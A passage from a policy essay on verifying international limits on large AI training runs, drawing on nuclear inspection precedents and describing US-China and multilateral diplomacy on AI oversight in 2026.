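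A developer could also divide a secret training run among declared sites. Harack and colleagues think random tests of small jobs would catch a major attempt. If a developer split a run into 1,000 small jobs and inspectors randomly tested 1% of all small jobs, they would almost certainly test at least one from that run. Inspectors would still have to recognise that the job was part of a larger run.

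Military sites are harder to inspect because even their location may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest data centres in containers, which inspectors would examine before the military moved them to undisclosed places. Sealed monitors would then report on the chips without revealing their location. A simpler option, modelled on the nuclear rule for submarine fuel, would let a government declare the number of its military chips but not their location. The exempt number would have to be small, because even 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would avoid much of the problem.

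### Why start early?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews agreements on non-proliferation, US and Soviet missiles, and nuclear tests. It concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI training would be no harder than problems governments have already managed. Every year without a register adds to the stock of old chips, which supports Baker's point about preparation.

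His rough calculations put direct spending on inspections and interruptions to data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear non-proliferation, assuming that the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centres and that ordinary chips offer no way round them. Disclosing the address of a data centre also seems less intrusive than disclosures states have already made. He points out that nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

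Baker's third lesson is that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. He therefore recommends a limited system for AI, with legal powers that governments can quickly extend, as well as research on ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

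He also reports that the strongest system of each type has had no known major failure, but he counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so this is limited evidence that the systems work. For non-proliferation, the strongest system includes the Additional Protocol, which was not in force in any of the five countries known to have run substantial secret programmes. The case for starting early doesn't depend on that record, because a simple chip register and a few trial visits would be worth having even if the stronger system never came.

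### A short-notice right for AI

The first agreement should include a right to visit places beyond the declared halls, modelled on complementary access. It might look like this:

| Place | Grounds | Notice | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared site | None needed | Two hours if inspectors are already there, otherwise 24 hours | Look around, follow cables, count chips |
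| Chip warehouses, repair shops and scrap dealers | A question about the register | 24 hours | Check serial numbers and shipping records |
| Any other building | Unexplained power use, cooling or missing chips | 24 hours, or two if chips might disappear | Look for chips, and leave once they have settled the question |
| Military sites | As above | 24 hours, with up to two more days to cover equipment | Look for and count AI chips only |

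With a day's notice, an operator could delete a model or alter a log, but could not remove 10 MW of cooling equipment. Small sites are more difficult because a crew could load 1,000 chips, in 125 servers, onto lorries overnight, so inspectors should be able to watch the exits as soon as they give notice. If a government refused a visit, it should have three days to answer the inspectors' question in another way, for example with electricity records. After that, the inspectorate should have to report the refusal to every member.

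Somebody also has to decide when to use the right to inspect. Wasil and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections at short notice when a breach is suspected, and to the nuclear test ban treaty, under which a member could request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Letting states request visits would make use of the intelligence they gather. But a request is a public accusation, and a government might make one to harass a rival or to see inside its data centres. The IAEA's special inspections show the opposite danger, that everyone will be too wary to request an inspection.

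With automatic triggers, no one has to make an accusation before an inspection. The agreement could require a visit whenever a shipment of chips fails to arrive, a camera stops transmitting, or a site's unexplained chip-hours exceed the inspectorate's detection goal. Harack and colleagues describe chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run at full speed, so a late renewal request could trigger an immediate inspection. They caution that chips often break down, so a late request from one chip is weak evidence. The trigger should require late requests from many chips at the same time. Even then, an inspectorate that tested 500 sites every month would make about 60 unnecessary visits a year with a 1% false-alarm rate, and 300 with a 5% rate.

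Automatic triggers would work best at declared sites, where instruments can alert inspectors. Hidden sites have no instruments, so inspectors will need a tip unless missing chips or power records point to the site. The agreement should therefore allow both automatic triggers and requests from states, with a limit on the requests. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, capped inspections at 18 a year. If each member of an AI agreement could request two visits a year without publishing its evidence, no government could harass a rival for long, and frequent use would make each request seem less like an accusation.

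## Would the states that lead in AI accept inspection?

By late November 2026, the United States and China had announced no agreement to admit foreign inspectors to their AI data centres, and neither seemed close to one. Twenty-two leaders from other countries had called on governments to explore an international body that could verify rules on AI, but few of those countries have large training runs to inspect. The nuclear system has had a similar gap since 1970, because the countries that already had the bomb have not had to accept inspection.

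### The nuclear bargain

A country that gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspection under the NPT gets the right to civil nuclear technology, and under Article IV, members with advanced industries promise to share equipment and knowledge. The country's neighbours usually give up nuclear weapons too, which probably mattered more to many governments than any reactor. However, the treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors.

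The NPT's inspection rules looked unfair to countries with growing nuclear industries. Inspections would add to a German reactor company's costs and might expose its trade secrets, while an American competitor would face no inspections. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by promising to open all American nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards, except those the government excluded for national security. The *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* analysis calls this offer critical to persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to accept the NPT.

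The United States was slow to keep its promise. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, but the United States did not sign its voluntary-offer agreement until November 1977, and the agreement came into force in December 1980.

Much the same happened with the Additional Protocol. During the negotiations, many non-nuclear-weapon states urged the United States, the Protocol's strongest supporter, to accept the new rules too. The United States signed in June 1998, and 61 states had signed protocols by the end of March 2002. Colin Powell told the president that the American signature had been a significant factor in many of the early decisions to sign. Powell was seeking the Senate's approval, so he had good reason to stress this, but the claim fits what happened with Germany and Japan. The American Protocol did not come into force until 2009, so a promise of equal treatment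 evidently had some value even when it was incomplete and carried out late.

### The national security exclusion

The United States may exclude any activity of "direct national security significance" from its Protocol, along with the places and information associated with it. It alone decides what qualifies, through the government department concerned. Instead of excluding a site completely, it can use managed access to protect military secrets, a right that non-nuclear-weapon states do not have. According to the analysis, the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at civil sites, and the IAEA "knows and accepts" this.

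In a country without nuclear weapons, such an exclusion would make inspection nearly pointless, because the inspectors are looking for a secret weapons programme. It does much less harm in the United States, which everyone knows has nuclear weapons. Inspections there instead serve to spread the commercial burden and let the agency develop techniques that it can use in other countries.

An exclusion of this kind would damage AI inspection far more than nuclear inspection. The nuclear-weapon states can keep much of their military work at separate plants, but a single data centre or model can serve both a defence ministry and the public. If the American government could exclude every site associated with national security, it could probably exclude most of the sites that China would want to see.

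Limiting the size of the exclusion might not prevent a state from hiding a large training run. Suppose the United States had a million AI chips and could exclude only 2% of them. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier examples, those 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under five months. Inspectors could account for every other chip and still miss a training run large enough to fall under California's law.

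### What if the exempt states are the ones that matter?

The NPT could exempt five nuclear-armed states because its main purpose was to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The largest AI developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty that copied the NPT would send inspectors to Norway and Kenya but not to the companies in California and Hangzhou. The two leaders might like such a treaty because it would restrain only their future competitors, but they would learn nothing about each other, and other countries would get no assurance about the most capable models.

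Both countries can also veto any UN Security Council action against themselves, so inspection would last only as long as each of them wanted it. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union worked the same way. A government that expelled the other side's inspectors could expect to lose its own access. This can be a strong reason to keep an agreement, but only if each side wants to inspect something the other has.

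### Is the nuclear analogy wrong?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, have criticised the nuclear analogy, as have Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, and a 2023 article from Chatham House, a British research institute. Between them, they object that private companies own AI, that it has many ordinary uses, that governments have weak incentives to join, and that no treaty bans anything that inspectors could check for.

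**Private ownership.** Governments built most of the early nuclear industry and could open their own plants by giving an order, but they would have to pass laws to open companies' data centres. Germany and Japan worried about nuclear inspection partly because their companies had secrets to protect, yet those companies now admit inspectors under national law. Belfield adds that an AI inspectorate could focus on five to ten very large companies. He finds between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that nuclear exporters jointly control, compared with one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. I expect the companies' political influence to be a bigger obstacle than private ownership, since a government that thinks its economy depends on a few developers will hesitate to let foreign inspectors into their buildings.

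**General use.** The same AI chips can translate a menu, design a drug or plan a cyberattack, so an inspector who finds them running learns little about their purpose. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. This compares manufacturers with countries. Belfield counts manufacturers on both sides, which is better evidence for the same point. Brundage accepts that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres far more easily than the top 100 or 1,000. They might also not notice if a company switched off an important safety feature. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for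 huge sites. The objection is therefore decisive against an agency that tries to supervise all uses of AI, but not against one that checks the largest training runs.

The NPT offered civil nuclear technology to countries that lacked it, but a similar offer would give the United States little incentive to accept inspection, because it already has the chips and models that others want. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This could persuade importers, but not the country that controls the exports. Brundage's answer, which also applies to the leaders, is that rivals could agree on minimum standards and audit each other against them, since almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build. Each rival would then have less reason to abandon caution for fear that the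 other already had.

IAEA inspectors check whether states are keeping a promise not to build nuclear weapons, and there is no equivalent promise for AI. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel prize winners, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments look almost certain to miss that date. However, IAEA safeguards began years before the NPT, and governments could likewise start with a duty to declare large training runs, which inspectors could verify. The lack of a prohibition would matter more once inspectors found something, because governments would not have agreed how to respond.

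They might also have very little time to decide. Brundage notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, while a dangerous change to an AI system might take months or minutes. He concludes that an "IAEA for AI" may eventually be necessary but would not be enough, because the IAEA's credibility did not prevent a war over Iran.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the body it proposed to the IAEA, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. The text of the appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is more cautious and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes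 certain capability thresholds. It also calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. It does not mention training compute, data centres or inspectors.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the appeal. Reports differ on how many supporters it had. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, reports 21 countries and the Commission.

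All 20 countries on the original list have joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining. They know what inspection involves, but most would give up little by accepting it for AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

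AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks the appeal is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking. He is right that this would be faster, but it can't replace international verification because American enforcement against an American company would do little to reassure China.

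On 23 September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. Their companies can invite evaluators into their offices, but only the American government can accept inspection under a treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have preferred to talk to each other. After Trump and Xi met in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). EconoTimes reported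 that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to a world body but not to a deal between two governments. That distinction would favour mutual inspection over an agency like the IAEA, if he accepted inspection at all.

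The most specific result from Shenzhen, as Bessent described it, was the two presidents' agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. A rule about military decisions would be extremely hard to verify, because inspectors could count every chip in a command centre without learning whether an officer had approved a strike.

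China has also backed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July, and the total later reached 38, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru. The organization's listed tasks include sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research, but not inspection.

These commitments differ greatly in how much they would reveal:

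| What a government agrees to | What other governments would learn | Who had agreed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explore an international institution | Nothing about its AI projects | The signatories of the September call |
| Warn others of serious incidents | What it chooses to report | The United States and China |
| Exchange testing methods | How it tests models, but not which ones it is training | Expected between the United States and China |
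| Declare chips and large training runs to other governments | Its own figures, unchecked | No agreement announced |
| Admit foreign inspectors | Whether those figures are true | No agreement announced |

### What could persuade them?

The inducement Belfield emphasises, access to chips, would work best on countries that cannot make their own. It is much less promising for China. The United States already restricts chip sales to keep its lead, and on 16 November it tightened the limits, including those on renting chips in overseas data centres. It would have to reverse this policy before it could offer chips in return for inspection. China might not want them anyway. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. If it succeeds, inspectors will also lose some of the advantage of a concentrated supply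 chain.

Shared benefits could matter more to American allies. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes mixed reactions among allies to this demonstration that Washington could cut off access instantly. At the G7 summit that month, Ursula von der Leyen argued that shared access was in both sides' "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

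A treaty could give countries that accept inspection a more secure right to use these models. That would resemble the nuclear bargain and carry similar risks. India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, and a country with guaranteed access to a powerful model might misuse it too. The United States would also give up a way to pressure its allies, and would probably want more in return than the right to inspect their data centres.

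Inspection would benefit the two leading AI states most by letting each see what the other is doing. Accascina, a former UN official, argues that Washington and Moscow seemed just as unlikely to cooperate in 1953, four years before the IAEA opened, but eventually decided that they preferred mutual visibility. The precedent is weaker than this suggests, because the IAEA did not open either country's weapons programme to the other, and the two did not station inspectors at each other's missile factories until the missile treaty of 1987. The early IAEA is better evidence that rivals can agree to inspect other countries.

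If American developers are ahead, China would also have more to learn from mutual inspection of data centres than the United States would. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so his government would need strong protection for trade secrets before it agreed to inspection. Fear of a secret Chinese project could still outweigh the risk to trade secrets, especially if American intelligence agencies became less confident that they could find one.

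Trump's plans for data centres could make American consent to inspection even more important. KJZZ reports that he announced penalties for companies that build them abroad. If the policy works, more of the world's largest training runs will take place in the United States, where no foreign government can authorise an inspection.

### Smaller starting points

Governments can begin by cooperating in ways that don't require them to open data centres to inspectors. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed on 12 November to explore closer work between their national AI institutes on testing and security. This could produce common methods and train staff, though neither country would learn much about hidden training runs. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global agreement during his country's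 coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc.

Accascina proposes a small UN unit to evaluate models, using staff and facilities that the UN already has. The unit would invite developers to offer it the same voluntary testing agreements they have with Britain and the United States. The plan would need no treaty, and developers might welcome a certificate that other countries trusted. But the unit would test finished models rather than check training compute, and the June directive suggests that Washington could stop a company from cooperating.

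Without waiting for the states that lead in AI, the countries behind the September call could declare the large data centres on their own territory and let inspectors from another signatory count the chips. After even two or three trial visits, they would have accepted inspection themselves as well as endorsing it, and they would know more about which procedures companies could tolerate. American cloud companies might object to visits at sites they own abroad, but the host governments could make access a condition of building there.

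The United States and China could each make a voluntary offer too. One training site in each country, with no military customers, would be enough for a first exchange. Their inspectors could practise counting chips, reading meters and protecting secrets, although neither government could draw conclusions about the other's whole programme from a single site. Trump and Xi could discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times reports they expect to meet again. The UN General Assembly also plans an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, ahead of a wider dialogue in May 2027.
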